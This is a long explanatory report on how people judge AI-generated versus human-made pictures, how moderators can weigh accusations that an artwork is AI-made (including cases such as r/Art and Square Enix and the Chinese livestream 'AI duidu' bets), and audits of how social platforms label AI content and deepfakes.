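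Rankings like these exaggerate the preference. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) reanalysed the answers of 9,152 people who had named a favourite picture and also judged its origin. AI-generated pictures made up 55.6% of the favourites and 52.2% of the other pictures the same people judged, a real but small lead. Among the people most hostile to AI art, 47% chose an AI-generated favourite, although 52% of the pictures were AI-generated. This group therefore slightly preferred human pictures, although Alexander writes that they "still preferred AI paintings to humans".

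Alexander also chose the pictures to make the test hard. He took well-regarded human works and the best submissions from people who make AI art. He threw out AI pictures with garbled text or misshapen hands and avoided most pictures in the glossy "house style" of DALL-E 3, which he thought everyone would recognise. He acknowledges that this makes the test unrepresentative. Some respondents may hate the many bad AI pictures they come across, which his test didn't include.

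Read objects that the test compared AI pictures with compressed JPEGs of paintings. Ingres's *The Apotheosis of Homer*, which hangs in the Louvre and measures roughly 12 feet by 16, loses much of its effect on a phone. Read also argues that AI pictures win because they are comforting, easy kitsch, which people love. He calls the most popular picture in the test, an AI-generated riverside café, "art for a dentist's office". If he is right, the test measured which pictures please people at a glance, and a different test might favour pictures that reward a longer look.

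One of Alexander's friends, a digital artist, criticised an AI-generated ruin called *Ancient Gate* more specifically. She noticed that its ornaments didn't look like worn-down versions of anything, and that the two columns had different features for no reason. She said human artists leave a detail vague when they don't know what it should be. Viewers can check this kind of criticism against the picture, and it would be just as fair if a person had painted the gate.

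*The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (Gajewska, 2025) reports a smaller test, in which 46 Polish master's students rated four unlabelled pictures on a five-point scale. The two AI-generated pictures averaged 3.3 and the two human ones 3.2, a difference that could easily be chance. The individual comparisons gave clear results in opposite directions. Jason Allen's AI-generated *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* scored 3.9 against 2.7 for a 17th-century painting of a salon, while a DALL-E 2 picture of a dinosaur party scored 3.0 against 3.4 for a work by the digital artist Mike Winkelmann. Four pictures are too few to support Gajewska's conclusion, which is roughly that AI art in general is as good as human art.

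In a separate task, the students picked the AI picture out of a pair 75% of the time, but judged single pictures correctly only 46% of the time. One pair set Klimt's *The Kiss* beside an AI variation of it, and 93.5% of the students chose correctly, probably in part because they knew the painting. OpenAI had chosen most of the AI pictures to publicise DALL-E 2.

Both tests used generators that are now out of date. Wang and colleagues used a much newer one, but people rated only AI-generated pictures, so the experiments can't show whether people now like AI pictures more or less than human-made ones.

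### People credit their favourites to humans

People still guess the source of a picture when the label is hidden. Chen and colleagues found that people called their own favourite picture human-made 76.6% of the time, while other people called the same pictures human-made 54.6% of the time. The gap was still about 22 points after adjusting for how readily each person said "human" and how human each picture looked to everyone. It was almost the same whether the favourite was AI-generated or human-made.

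Among the people most hostile to AI art whose favourite was AI-generated, 80% thought that a person had made it. Yet they were slightly more accurate on the test overall than the people who liked AI art most (63.9% against 60.3%).

People may enjoy a picture more because they think a person made it, or they may decide a person made it because they enjoy it, and both may be true. Respondents named their favourite after judging all 50 pictures, so the data can't separate the two explanations. Chen and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which people rated poems before guessing who had written them. The link between liking a work and thinking a person made it was still there, so it doesn't depend on guessing first.

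This also affects how to read a 2024 study by Simone Grassini and Mika Koivisto, which Lichtenberg and PetaPixel cite in their articles about the Monet. The articles say that people rated pictures lower after learning that AI had made them. But according to Chen and colleagues' summary, participants rated each picture and estimated its origin themselves. They gave lower ratings to the pictures they believed were AI-generated, possibly because they suspected AI when they disliked a picture.

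### Why AI pictures can seem worse than they are

People form their opinion of AI pictures from the ones they recognise. If bad AI pictures are easier to recognise, the ones people recognise will be worse than the average AI picture.

Suppose a feed contains 100 AI-generated pictures, of which 40 are crude and 60 are polished. A viewer spots 90% of the crude ones and 30% of the polished ones. The viewer has then spotted 36 crude pictures and 18 polished ones, and missed 4 crude and 42 polished. Two thirds of the spotted pictures are crude, so the viewer concludes that most AI pictures are crude, when the true figure is 40%.

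The distortion depends on how much easier crude pictures are to spot than polished ones. Here the viewer is three times as likely to spot a crude picture, so the ratio of crude to polished pictures rises from 2:3 overall to 2:1 among the spotted ones. If the viewer spotted both kinds at the same rate, there would be no distortion, however many pictures they missed.

Mistaking human pictures for AI skews the comparison between AI and human work further. Suppose the feed also has 100 human-made pictures, again 40 crude and 60 polished, and the viewer mistakes 30% of the crude ones and 10% of the polished ones for AI.

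| | Crude | Polished | Share that is crude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated pictures | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Human-made pictures | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Pictures the viewer calls AI | 48 | 24 | 67% |
| Pictures the viewer takes for human-made | 32 | 96 | 25% |

The two groups are equally good, but AI pictures seem far worse to this viewer. Nothing in the feed corrects the impression, because the viewer mistook 42 polished AI pictures for human work and counts them as evidence of how good human artists are.

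The numbers are invented, but the assumptions behind them are reasonable. Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues found that the most convincing pictures were harder to recognise as AI-generated than unselected ones from the same prompts, and recognition in Tan and colleagues' test varied greatly between generators. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that people are also more likely to think a human made a picture if they like it, though this is only a correlation.

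However, an AI image can be easy to recognise without being crude. A glossy picture in DALL-E's house style can be technically polished and still easy to spot, while a dull fake snapshot may pass unnoticed. For someone who likes the gloss, the effect could be reversed.

The selection effect undermines the inference from "the AI pictures I notice are bad" to "AI pictures are bad". Complaints about a feed can still be fair, because the 36 crude pictures are real and annoying.

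Feeds probably make AI pictures look worse than average, and experiments probably make them look better because they use selected pictures. Alexander threw out the worst submissions, Gajewska used pictures that OpenAI had posted, and Bellaiche and colleagues chose paintings they considered high quality. A fairer estimate would come from having people rate a random sample of pictures of known origin, shown without labels.

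### Whether it is a bias to care who made a picture

Many people think it should matter who made an artwork, and calling the label effect a "bias" assumes that it shouldn't. Bellaiche and colleagues cite an experiment by Newman and Bloom in which people preferred artworks described as originals to identical ones described as forgeries, a preference few would call irrational.

A review of the research, *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks*, notes that facts about an artist's life, intentions and skill also change how people judge human art. These facts increase understanding and interest more than they increase pleasure.

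The reply is strong for the judgements that labels affect most. Skill is a quality of the maker, so it makes sense to revise an estimate of it after learning who made the picture. A buyer may reasonably pay less for a picture if someone could generate a thousand more like it. Whether a picture is profound may depend on whether anyone meant something by it. Lowering these ratings isn't a mistake if the label is accurate.

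The case for considering an image's origin is much weaker when judging its composition and colour. A poster of the Munich *Water Lilies* is worth far less than the canvas, but its composition is no worse. If someone says that the reflections in a picture are incoherent, changing the label doesn't affect whether they are right.

Knowing that a painter chose a brushstroke may change how it looks to someone, as a defender of the label might argue, but that person should then be able to point to what they now notice. The people who criticised the Monet did point to details, and most of these had seemed wrong only because they thought a model had made the picture. A reply that Futurism quotes gave a better kind of reason, that a model does not paint "with advanced myopia and dramatic gusto", although it was wrong about this picture.

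The comparison with forgery also has limits. Some of the anger at forgeries comes from the forger's lie about who made the work. An honestly labelled AI picture involves no such lie, but one that a seller passes off as hand-painted is much closer to a forgery.

The word "AI" may also be too vague to justify a large change in someone's opinion of a picture. It can describe a picture generated from a five-word prompt or one that an illustrator mostly drew by hand. In Horton and colleagues' sixth experiment, everyone saw a painting described as a collaboration between an artist and an AI program. People who had first seen a painting with an AI label credited the artist with 54% of the work, compared with 37% among those who had first seen one with a human label. Both groups read the same description, so their estimates depended heavily on the comparison and little on information about what the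 artist had done.

### Judging a picture before learning its source

This procedure suits a competition jury or a forum vote. One person can follow most of it alone by covering the caption and comments.

1. **Hide the source.** Someone who isn't judging should remove the username, caption, hashtags and any platform label. Mix the picture with others of the same kind, and show them all at the same size.
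2. **Ask a neutral question.** "What works, and what doesn't?" is better than "What's wrong with this?"
3. **Judge only what is visible.** Score the composition, the colour, and whether the details make sense. Give a reason for each score that someone else could check against the picture. Leave out skill, effort and price for now, because they depend on who made it.
4. **Write down a guess about the source and how sure you are.** A judge who is certain that a picture is AI-generated isn't judging blind, even with the label hidden. If several judges are taking part, they should score separately before they talk.
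5. **Learn the source, and get the details.** Ask which parts a person made and which a model generated. If nobody can confirm the source, keep the visible scores and leave the rest open.
6. **Now judge skill, price and meaning.** Opinions about consent or artists' income also belong here. Record them separately from the visible scores, so that the artist can tell which objections are about the picture.
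7. **Change a visible score only for a visible reason.** Imagine that the source were the other way round and ask whether the criticism would still hold. "The background is vague" would apply to many of Monet's own paintings.

A competition that bans AI-generated pictures should judge whether an entry is eligible separately from how good it is, because a picture can be good and still break the rule.

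## Handling an accusation that a work is AI-generated

Forums and competitions that ban AI-generated pictures mostly enforce the ban after someone accuses an artist of breaking it. Some accusers have been wrong, others were right although the artist denied it, and in some disputes only the artist knows how the picture was made.

### False accusations

On 27 December 2022, Ben Moran, an illustrator based in Vietnam, posted a digital painting called *A Muse in Warzone* on r/Art, a Reddit forum with about 22 million members. Moderators removed it and banned Moran under the forum's rule against AI art, but according to Artnet News, Moran's studio had made the picture as a commissioned book cover. PC Gamer's *Artist banned from art subreddit because their work looked AI-generated* reports that another member of the studio began it and Moran finished it.

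Moran appealed and offered to send the Photoshop file, according to Hyperallergic's *Artist Banned From Subreddit Over Work Resembling AI Art*. The moderator replied "I don't believe you" and said that, even if Moran had painted the picture, it was so obviously "an AI-prompted design that it doesn't matter", according to Niche Gamer's *Art subreddit bans artist whose style appears similar to AI-made art*. The moderator also advised Moran to find a different style. So many users protested that r/Art went private for several hours.

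The moderator turned down the evidence most likely to settle the question. The moderator also changed the accusation from how Moran had made the picture to how it looked, which Moran could not rebut with any file.

Game developers also complain that people use "AI slop" as an insult without proof, Foley (2026) reported in June in *"AI slop" has become a harmful insult hurled around with no evidence*. One case from December 2025 involved *Shrine's Legacy*, a role-playing game in the style of the 1990s. A Steam review called it "AI slop", which might only have meant that it was bad, but the review also said that ChatGPT had made it. The developer, Positive Concept Games, replied that people had done all the work, according to PC Gamer (2025). When some users demanded proof, the developer posted pictures of its code, Vice reports. Such pictures prove little, because generated code looks much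 the same.

Benn Jordan, a YouTube video maker, wrote in October 2026 that commenters had accused Jordan of using AI artwork in every video from the past couple of years. One accusation was about a font. *Not Everything is AI Art* shows how Jordan and a hired comic illustrator made one sequence, from the drawn page to the animated scene. Jordan gives only the illustrator's first name because the accusations might harm the illustrator's reputation, so the illustrator lost part of the credit for his work.

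Jordan also admits that a couple of licensed image files turned out to be AI-generated, so telling accusers that the videos contained no AI would have been an honest mistake.

The Yetee, a merchandise company, defended two designs by an artist who works as Thanuki. The Yetee's *An Open Letter About Our Artwork and AI* includes her sketches and a statement offering her files and layers. Critics had pointed to the differences between her styles, and she answered that she enjoys not being locked into one. A consistent style isn't enough to avoid suspicion, though, since Moran's looked too much like AI.

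According to *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026), which draws on earlier reports, accusations have fallen disproportionately on Black and other nonwhite authors. New artists who haven't yet developed a recognisable style are also more likely to be accused.

### Denials that were wrong, and one that nobody has settled

On 4 January 2024 Wizards of the Coast, which publishes the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, posted an advertisement showing cards in a Victorian-style laboratory. Fans noticed faults in the background, including the marks on a pressure gauge. The company replied that the art "was created by humans and not AI", according to PC Gamer's *Wizards of the Coast reverses course, admits to using AI*.

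Three days later, Wizards of the Coast admitted the mistake. In a statement reproduced in Bell of Lost Souls' *WotC Swept Up In AI Art Controversy, Again, Over MTG Promo Art*, the company said that AI components in tools such as Photoshop "crept into our marketing creative", although a person had made the overall image. The art came from an outside vendor, and GeekWire reported that the company would adjust its AI policy.

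The company's admission settled the case. Its first denial may have been sincere, since it hadn't made the picture and may not have asked the vendor about every tool used. A denial from the person who made the work is therefore much stronger evidence.

It is still disputed whether the game publisher Square Enix used AI to make a cover for a *Kingdom Hearts* collection. The North American cover, revealed in June 2026, showed Donald Duck with the wrong number of fingers on one hand. It spread out characters who had been grouped together in the original artwork, exposing a hand that another figure had hidden. Some fans guessed that an AI tool had filled the gaps. According to Gach (2026), in *The Kingdom Hearts AI Art Controversy Has Be Cleared Up*, Square Enix said its team had made the art without generative AI and blamed human error, but gave few details. It also replaced the picture.

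Fabris (2026), in *Square Enix s'embourbe dans des excuses*, reports that fans didn't believe Square Enix's explanation. The explanation could be true, because a person extending someone else's drawing can also miscount fingers. Working files would be far better evidence than the company's statement. After the affair, May (2026) concluded in *The Square Enix AI fiasco convinces me we all need to start* that sketches and drafts may be the only proof an artist has.

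### How often commenters accuse

The largest count of accusations on art forums is now mainly of historical interest. In *Examining the Prevalence and Dynamics of AI-Generated Media in Art Subreddits*, Matatov, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2024) identified 140 Reddit forums for visual art and analysed posts up to the end of 2023 from the 57 whose archives they could get. They searched image posts and their comments for 68 AI-related keywords and used GPT-4o to sort the results.

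Posters declared AI use in 5,998 posts and commenters suggested it in about 4,375, but only 576 posts were in both groups. In 2022 and 2023, the two groups together made up 0.49% of all image posts. This figure leaves out AI images that nobody declared or noticed, so it isn't the share of AI images on the forums. The researchers also didn't check whether the suspicions were correct, and GPT-4o classified only 84% of a test sample of comments correctly.

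Declarations of AI use peaked in August 2022 and then fell, while suspicion rose from that month and stayed high for longer. Posters may have lost interest in AI images or stopped admitting to them, and the data can't separate the two. The share of accusations with a negative tone also rose during 2023. In forums with no rule on AI, it went from 28% early in the year to 51% in the last three months, and in forums that banned AI, from 39% to 42%.

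About a fifth of posts suspected of being AI-generated drew an accusation within an hour of going up. In forums that banned AI, about 40% of first accusations arrived within an hour of the post's first comment, compared with less than 30% in other forums.

Suspected posts also had more upvotes and comments than other image posts. Matatov and colleagues suggest that the more attention a picture gets, the more likely someone is to call it AI. A larger audience would produce this pattern even if nobody envied successful artists. Suppose that one viewer in 1,000 wrongly takes a human-made picture for AI and says so. The chance of at least one such comment is then about 10% with 100 viewers, 63% with 1,000 and over 99% with 5,000.

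Elmas found that members of r/RealOrAI grew more likely to call real posts AI over the year to April 2026. People who visit an art forum to look at art may be less suspicious, but Jordan's comment section suggests that some aren't.

### The chance that an accused picture is AI-generated

An accusation should raise a moderator's estimate that a picture is AI-generated. The size of the increase depends on how common AI pictures are on the forum and on the likelihood ratio, which is the share of AI pictures that accusers call AI divided by the share of human-made pictures that they call AI. Members of r/RealOrAI called 80% of AI pictures and 33% of human-made pictures AI, so their likelihood ratio is 0.80 ÷ 0.33, or about 2.4.

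The likelihood ratio of 2.4 is easiest to use with odds. On a forum where one picture in ten is AI-generated, the odds that a given picture is AI-generated are 1 to 9, or 0.11. An accusation raises them to 0.11 × 2.4 = 0.27, which is a probability of 0.27 / 1.27, or about 21%. On a forum where half the pictures are AI-generated, an accusation raises the odds from 1 to 2.4, which is a probability of about 71%. The same accusation is therefore probably wrong on the first forum and probably right on the second.

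The table shows how strong the remaining evidence has to be. A strength of 10 means the evidence is ten times as likely to appear if AI generated the picture as if a person made it.

| AI share of pictures on the forum | Chance that an accused picture is AI | Further strength needed to reach 50% | Further strength needed to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 41 | About 780 |
| 10% | 21% | 3.7 | 71 |
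| 25% | 45% | 1.2 | 24 |
| 50% | 71% | None | 7.8 |

A general "AI look" can't be evidence with a strength of 71, because many human-made pictures have it too. A decoded watermark might be that strong, and so might finding the same picture on an account that admits to generating its posts. Five comments that all point at the same hand count as one piece of evidence, so their strengths can't be multiplied together.

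These figures assume that the accuser is as accurate as r/RealOrAI members as a group. A single accusation under a picture that 5,000 people have seen is much weaker evidence, because in the example above nearly every human-made picture with that many viewers would attract one. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so the moderator's estimate stays near the forum's base rate.

How certain a moderator needs to be depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. A moderator who thinks that wrongly removing one artist's picture is as bad as leaving 19 AI pictures up should remove a picture only when more than 95% sure it is AI-generated. If the ratio is 4 to 1, 80% is enough.

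Evidence from the artist works the same way. Suppose nine in ten honest artists can send a convincing layered file, which keeps the parts of a digital painting separate, and one in ten people who generated their picture with AI can fake one. A convincing file then divides the odds that the picture is AI-generated by 9, so the 71% falls to 21% and the 21% falls to 3%.

A missing file is weaker evidence. If, to use invented rates, 40% of honest artists have nothing to send because they paint on paper or merged their layers, and 90% of cheats have nothing either, a cheat is only 2.25 times as likely as an honest artist to have no file. On the forum where one picture in ten is AI-generated, a missing file raises the probability of cheating from 21% to 38%. A moderator who treats a missing file as proof is assuming that nearly every honest artist keeps one.

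### AI duidu: drawing live for a vote

In one Chinese community, artists and clients settle disputes over whether a work is AI-generated with an AI duidu, a bet in which the accused artist has to draw on a livestream. For *But Can You Draw It Live?*, Shen, Carrera and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people who had taken part in one as accusers, accused artists or intermediaries. The community trades in anime-style character drawings, often for birthdays or profile pictures. Its clients know about image generators but want to pay for a person's work and care. They object mainly to artists who misrepresent their work, and some also worry that an artist will feed a client's character designs into a model without permission.

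A case starts with a suspicion, which people often keep to themselves. Those who speak up cite visual faults, such as a braided chain that breaks off where it meets another. They also cite a change from the artist's earlier style, or a layered file in which a highly finished detail has no rougher painting underneath. A rude or defiant reply from the artist often makes matters worse. Either side can then propose the bet, and accused artists do so surprisingly often.

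The two sides agree on terms and find an intermediary to hold the stakes, which are usually two to three times the artist's price for a commission. Sometimes the loser only has to apologise in public. The accuser normally sets a subject that resembles the disputed picture in character, angle or style, and often reveals it only once the stream has begun, so that the artist can't generate a version beforehand. In stricter cases, one device shares the artist's screen while another films the hands and desk. Streams now normally last about two hours, although some have lasted overnight.

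Recognised artists and experienced clients then vote in an online survey, after showing a platform certificate or receipts for past commissions. They look at how the artist drafts, draws lines and handles difficult details, and at whether odd errors in the disputed picture reappear. In one case 157 of 202 voters decided that the artist had used AI, and in another 252 of 287 did. The intermediary announces the result and pays the winner.

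The practice developed from weaker checks. Commission platforms review the finished picture and a few work-in-progress images, and people stopped trusting recordings once AI could fake them. The earliest livestreams involved no money, but participants later added stakes to discourage artists from dropping out and to compensate those who turned out to be innocent.

Few artists seem to collect that compensation. The interviewees described 20 bets, of which the accuser won ten, eight collapsed and two were still running. One interviewee estimated that only "maybe ten or twenty" artists had ever cleared themselves. Another said this was because artists whose work has no visible problems are rarely challenged. That may be right, but the researchers note that they interviewed few accused artists, and nobody can check the votes against the truth. Some artists who lost gave clients partial refunds,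 which comes close to an admission, though they might also have paid to end the harassment.

The bet disadvantages the artist in several ways. Community members may treat a refusal or withdrawal as a sign of guilt, and they have also held artists' attempts to prove their innocence against them. One accused artist thought finishing a hand-made drawing was enough to win, and learned only after losing that this had never been the rule. Some intermediaries muted viewers who disagreed with the majority. Others took bribes, and one ran off with the money.

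The money matters less to participants than the artist's reputation. Artists who lose can be blacklisted and lose commissions, and some have lost their platform certificates through mass reporting. The stream is also hard on artists. One drew for four hours after a full day's work while viewers mocked her, and in another case bathroom breaks were limited to five minutes. Some artists avoid correcting a line in case it looks suspicious. One accused artist reported online abuse to the police, who opened a case.

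The test works best on someone who clearly can't draw at the level of the disputed picture. It can't catch a skilled artist who used AI to save time, because that person can draw a similar picture on request. Most participants accept this and see the bet mainly as a deterrent or, as one called it, "a filter".

Members also disagree about whether it counts as AI use to look for ideas, trace a generated image, copy a pose or use an automated brush. They broadly ask whether a person's skill and judgement remained central, but the survey in one case asked only whether the artist had used generative AI. The 157 voters who said yes may have been accusing the artist of quite different things.

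### Forms of proof

| Evidence | How it can mislead in a cheat's favour | How it can fail an honest artist |
|---|---|---|
| Layered file or sketches | The artist traces a generated picture or cuts it into layers | The artist deleted them or works straight onto paper |
| Recording of the work | AI can fake a drawing process | A viewer expects a drafting stage the artist skipped |
| Live drawing | A stand-in draws, or a skilled artist had used AI to save time | Nerves, tiredness, or a method that takes days |
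| Detector | An edited or re-photographed image escapes it | It flags human-made art |
| Signature | A model can add one | A newcomer's signature means nothing to a stranger |
| Testimony from a client or colleague | The witness lies or doesn't know | A freelancer worked alone |
| Earlier work in the same style | A model imitates the artist's own pictures | The artist is new or likes to experiment |

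A signature used to be some evidence of who made a cartoon. In *Now AI isn't just faking art, it's faking artists' signatures as well*, May (2026) reports that ChatGPT has put real cartoonists' names on imitation *New Yorker* cartoons.

Detectors, including the commercial ones in Ha and colleagues' test, vary too much in accuracy for a moderator to trust one without knowing its record. An automatic flag can also start a dispute. In the duidu study, one artist protested publicly after a commission platform identified her images as AI-generated.

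Layered files and sketches are usually the best evidence to start with, because many digital artists already have them and they show decisions that the finished picture hides. Several kinds of evidence are better than one, because someone who fakes a layered file also needs early sketches that match it and a believable answer to a question such as "Why did you move the left arm?" An honest artist can usually answer that easily, but may have forgotten if they finished the picture years ago.

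### Who should have to prove it

The argument for putting the burden of proof on artists is practical. An artist knows how the work was made and the accuser doesn't, so a rule against AI is hard to enforce if nobody can ask the artist for evidence. Saving a copy with its layers intact takes a digital illustrator very little effort. Clients who pay extra for human work can also fairly expect some evidence that they received it.

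The argument against making artists prove they didn't use AI is that an accusation takes almost no effort to make, while answering it can take hours. If any comment could oblige an artist to produce files, popular artists would spend much of their time doing so. It would be hardest for people who work on paper or can't share a client's unpublished material. Plagiarism Today's *Game Developer Falsely Accused of Using AI* (2026) argues that people who use AI in spaces meant for human work should have to disclose it, and that others shouldn't have to prove they didn't. It still advises creators to state their position on AI openly, since people with no way to raise a concern may put it in a public review, where even a suggestion of AI use does harm.

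Disclosure alone won't deal with people who lie. Shen and colleagues also point out that communities put much effort into catching suspected AI users but have few ways to restore a wrongly accused artist's reputation. Artists respond by archiving their sketches and recordings, and may avoid trying new styles because a sudden change looks suspicious.

The duidu puts some burden on accusers, who have to stake money and face criticism if they lose. Accusers should bear a burden, though not through a bet. They should first have to give specific evidence that a moderator can check, and only then should the artist have to answer. More can be asked of artists who know the terms in advance. A competition that tells entrants to keep their working files can reasonably disqualify a winner who has none, but a forum that never mentioned files can't fairly ban someone for deleting them.

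### A procedure for moderators

1. **Check that the accusation would break a rule if it were true.** If the forum allows generated references and the accuser suspects one, close the case.
2. **Move the dispute out of the comments.** Lock the argument, leave the picture up, and ask the accuser to write to the moderators.
3. **Ask the accuser for something checkable.** A link to an earlier copy or one impossible detail is enough to continue. "It looks AI" isn't, and neither is the number of people who agree.
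4. **Look for evidence that doesn't need the artist.** Search for older copies, read any provenance signal and look through the account's history. A signal may mean only that the artist used AI to edit the picture.
5. **Estimate how common AI pictures are on this forum.** If the answer is one in ten, an accusation alone leaves the picture more likely to be human-made.
6. **Write to the artist privately and ask an open question.** "How did you make this, and with which tools?" lets someone mention a generative fill they hadn't thought of as AI. Offer a choice of evidence, such as layers, sketches, photographs or a client's confirmation, and allow at least a week. Don't require a livestream.
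7. **Give the evidence to someone who knows the medium.** Ideally that person hasn't read the comments. A missing drafting stage means something different in collage than in oil painting.
8. **Match the certainty to the penalty.** A moderator can ask for a correction on fairly weak evidence, but should be close to certain before a permanent ban. If the evidence remains unclear, the picture stays.
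9. **Announce the result where people saw the accusation.** If the artist is innocent, say so in a pinned comment and remove the accusations. Warn anyone who keeps accusing people without evidence.
10. **Let a different moderator hear the appeal.** Moran's offer of a Photoshop file deserved a reader who hadn't already decided.
11. **Keep a record of cases and reversals.** If appeals overturn a third of the bans, the moderators are probably acting on evidence that is too weak.

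## Putting labels on posts, and what the labels do

A platform label is a notice, such as "AI info" or "Contains AI-generated media", that the uploader or the platform can add to a post. Because it appears with the post itself, it also reaches people who never open the comments, where other users make their accusations. A label looks official, so an artist may find a wrong one harder to answer than a wrong comment.

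### How a label gets onto a post

1. **The uploader declares it.** Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube all let people switch on an AI label when they post. This can work even if the file carries no trace of its origin, but it depends on the uploader's honesty and on whether they think a retouched sky counts.
2. **The platform reads the file.** Its software looks for provenance signals, such as metadata or a C2PA record. The easiest cases are pictures from the platform's own generator.
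3. **The platform's detector judges the content.** YouTube introduced an internal detection system in May 2026, and Instagram applies some labels with a detector of its own.
4. **The platform chooses where to show the label.** Some labels appear directly on the post. Others are only in the description, which takes one or two clicks to open.
5. **The uploader may be able to remove it.** YouTube lets creators take off labels that its internal detector applied, but not labels that rest on more reliable signals.

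These steps can leave an AI-generated picture unlabelled if a declaration is missing or a signal is lost, and can put a label on a real photograph if a detector makes a mistake. A label can be misleading even when the file is read correctly, as happened at Meta.

### "Made with AI" on real photographs

In May 2024 Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, began labelling pictures "Made with AI", partly by reading industry-standard signals in the files. Photographers soon found the label on their own photographs. Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, complained to TechCrunch that it had appeared on his picture of a basketball game even though he had unticked the option. Other photographers found that removing a small blemish with Photoshop's generative tools was enough to trigger the label.

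In the Photoshop cases, the software had correctly recorded the use of a generative tool, and Meta's system had read that record. The mistake was in the label's wording, which described the whole photograph when the tool had changed only part of it. IPTC's vocabulary already distinguished wholly generated pictures from composites, so Meta could have made the same distinction whenever a file used those terms.

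On 1 July 2024 Meta changed the wording of its label to "AI info", which viewers can tap for an explanation. That September it moved the label into the post's menu for pictures that AI had only edited, and kept it visible on wholly generated ones. This was fairer to photographers, but it also made deceptive edits harder to notice. The picture of Alex Pretti with an added gun, for instance, was an edit of a real scene and was more harmful than most wholly generated pictures.

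### What the four platforms require now

Rijsbosch and colleagues checked the rules of four platforms in early August 2026.

| Platform | What uploaders must label | Stated ways of detecting AI | Where labels appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio | Meta's own AI tools, industry-standard signals | Some on the post, others only in the description |
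| TikTok | Realistic-looking scenes or people that AI generated or someone significantly edited | TikTok's AI effects, C2PA records | On the post |
| X | Nothing, though a label is available | None given | On the post |
| YouTube | Photorealistic content that AI generated or meaningfully altered | YouTube's AI tools, C2PA records, an internal system | Some on the post, others only in the description |

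Instagram's rule doesn't cover still images. Someone who posts a generated photograph of a flood there doesn't have to declare it, so the label depends on a signal in the file or on Meta's detector. X has no labelling requirement but prohibits certain synthetic and manipulated media.

The three platforms that require labels do so only for realistic content, so an illustrator who posts a generated watercolour usually does not have to label it. The labels will therefore be much less useful to people who want to avoid AI art than to people who worry about fake news photographs.

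A year earlier, in spring 2025, Gao and colleagues studied 40 platforms and found that 18 had policies on labelling AI-generated content, according to Rijsbosch and colleagues' summary.

### How many deepfakes carried a label

Rijsbosch and colleagues then examined what the four platforms label. At the end of August 2026 they used fresh accounts to collect 150 posts for each of 20 keywords on each platform. Fifteen keywords were about subjects where fakes can harm the public, such as "war", "trump", "migrants" and disasters like "flood". The other five were about AI itself, such as "madewithai". They removed duplicates, posts with several pictures and posts from before 25 August 2023, which left 10,722 posts. They collected only short videos on Instagram and YouTube, so the results are weaker evidence about still pictures than the total suggests.

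The researchers randomly sampled 500 posts, taking 100 from the risk searches and 25 from the AI searches on each platform. Three of them annotated the posts. All three judged the first 50, and two judged each of the rest. They settled disagreements by discussion.

They judged 177 of the 500 posts to be fully or partly generated or manipulated. Of these, 75 were deepfakes under their reading of EU law, meaning realistic content that a viewer could mistake for genuine. The risk searches produced 43 deepfakes among 400 posts, and the AI searches produced 32 among 100. Generative AI had probably produced 72 of the 75.

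Only 14 of the 43 deepfakes (33%) from the risk searches carried a label. With so few cases, the true rate for such searches could be from about 20% to 48%. The paper's abstract calls these labels "platform-applied", but the researchers also counted labels that uploaders had added with the platform's own tool, so the share that platforms labelled themselves may be lower.

The deepfakes in the sample had a median of 160,000 views but an average of 8 million, because a few had very large audiences. Some were fabricated war footage, and others hid a generated segment inside a longer compilation. Two to four weeks later, four of the deepfakes had disappeared, three from TikTok and one from Instagram. Platforms also restrict or remove content without labelling it, and the study didn't measure how often they did this before collection began.

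A missing label was therefore weak evidence that a post was genuine. On average, 9% of posts from the risk searches carried an AI label. If the same was true of the 400 annotated posts, about 364 had no label, and 29 of those were deepfakes. That means about 8% of the unlabelled posts were deepfakes, compared with about 11% of all the annotated posts.

Labels were far more common when the search terms mentioned AI. On Instagram, 74% of posts from those searches had a label, compared with 19% from the risk searches. People who write "madewithai" under a video already disclose that they used AI, so they may also be more willing to switch on the label and less likely to remove signals from the file.

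Some creators disclose AI in the picture itself. Of 141 posts that were AI-generated or 3D-rendered, 31 had a visible mark such as a watermark or a line of text. Fourteen of them had only a small Gemini sign in the bottom right corner, which many viewers wouldn't recognise. Most of the 31 already had a platform label or a mention of AI in the caption, so the marks added little.

The researchers labelled a post as generated or manipulated only if they saw clear signs, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. Two annotators agreed on whether a post was a deepfake 84% of the time before they discussed it, which shows that the legal definition leaves considerable room for judgement. The keywords also influenced what the platforms recommended, so none of the percentages applies to a whole platform.

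The study gives almost no information about false labels. Five posts carried a platform label even though the annotators had marked them "unclear" or found no sign of AI. The annotators may have missed a good fake, or the platform may have labelled a real recording, and the data can't show which. A case like Souza's could appear in this audit only as one of those five.

### Uploading 17 files and waiting a day

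In a second test, Rijsbosch and colleagues made the files themselves, so they knew for certain that these were AI-generated. On 21 September 2026 they used ten popular tools to generate realistic pictures and videos of a person walking down a street. Some tools made only pictures or only videos, so there were 17 files in total. They uploaded these from an empty account and checked for labels after 24 hours. YouTube accepted only the eight videos.

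The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%.

| | Instagram | TikTok | X | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test uploads labelled | 14 of 17 | 10 of 17 | 7 of 17 | 5 of 8 |
| Collected posts with a label, risk searches | 19% | 11% | 1% | 5% |
| Collected posts with a label, AI searches | 74% | 50% | 18% | 33% |
| Labels that viewers can see without opening the description | 60% | 100% | 100% | 82% |

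Instagram's lead depends partly on where it puts the labels. Six of its 14 labels, and one of YouTube's five, seem to have appeared only in the description. If so, viewers scrolling past would have seen a label on 29 of the 59 uploads, or about half.

Fifteen of the 17 files carried a machine-readable signal. The other two came from the generator Luma and had only a visible watermark. Leaving Luma out, the platforms labelled 34 of 52 uploads (65%) and showed no label on the other 18, although those files also carried a standard signal. TikTok lists C2PA records as one of its detection methods, but it labelled neither of the OpenAI files, both of which had a valid record. X labelled every file from Grok, Gemini, OpenAI and Runway and none from the other six tools.

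Instagram labelled one of the Luma files and YouTube labelled the other, so both platforms must use something besides standard signals, perhaps a detector that recognises the watermark or the look of the content.

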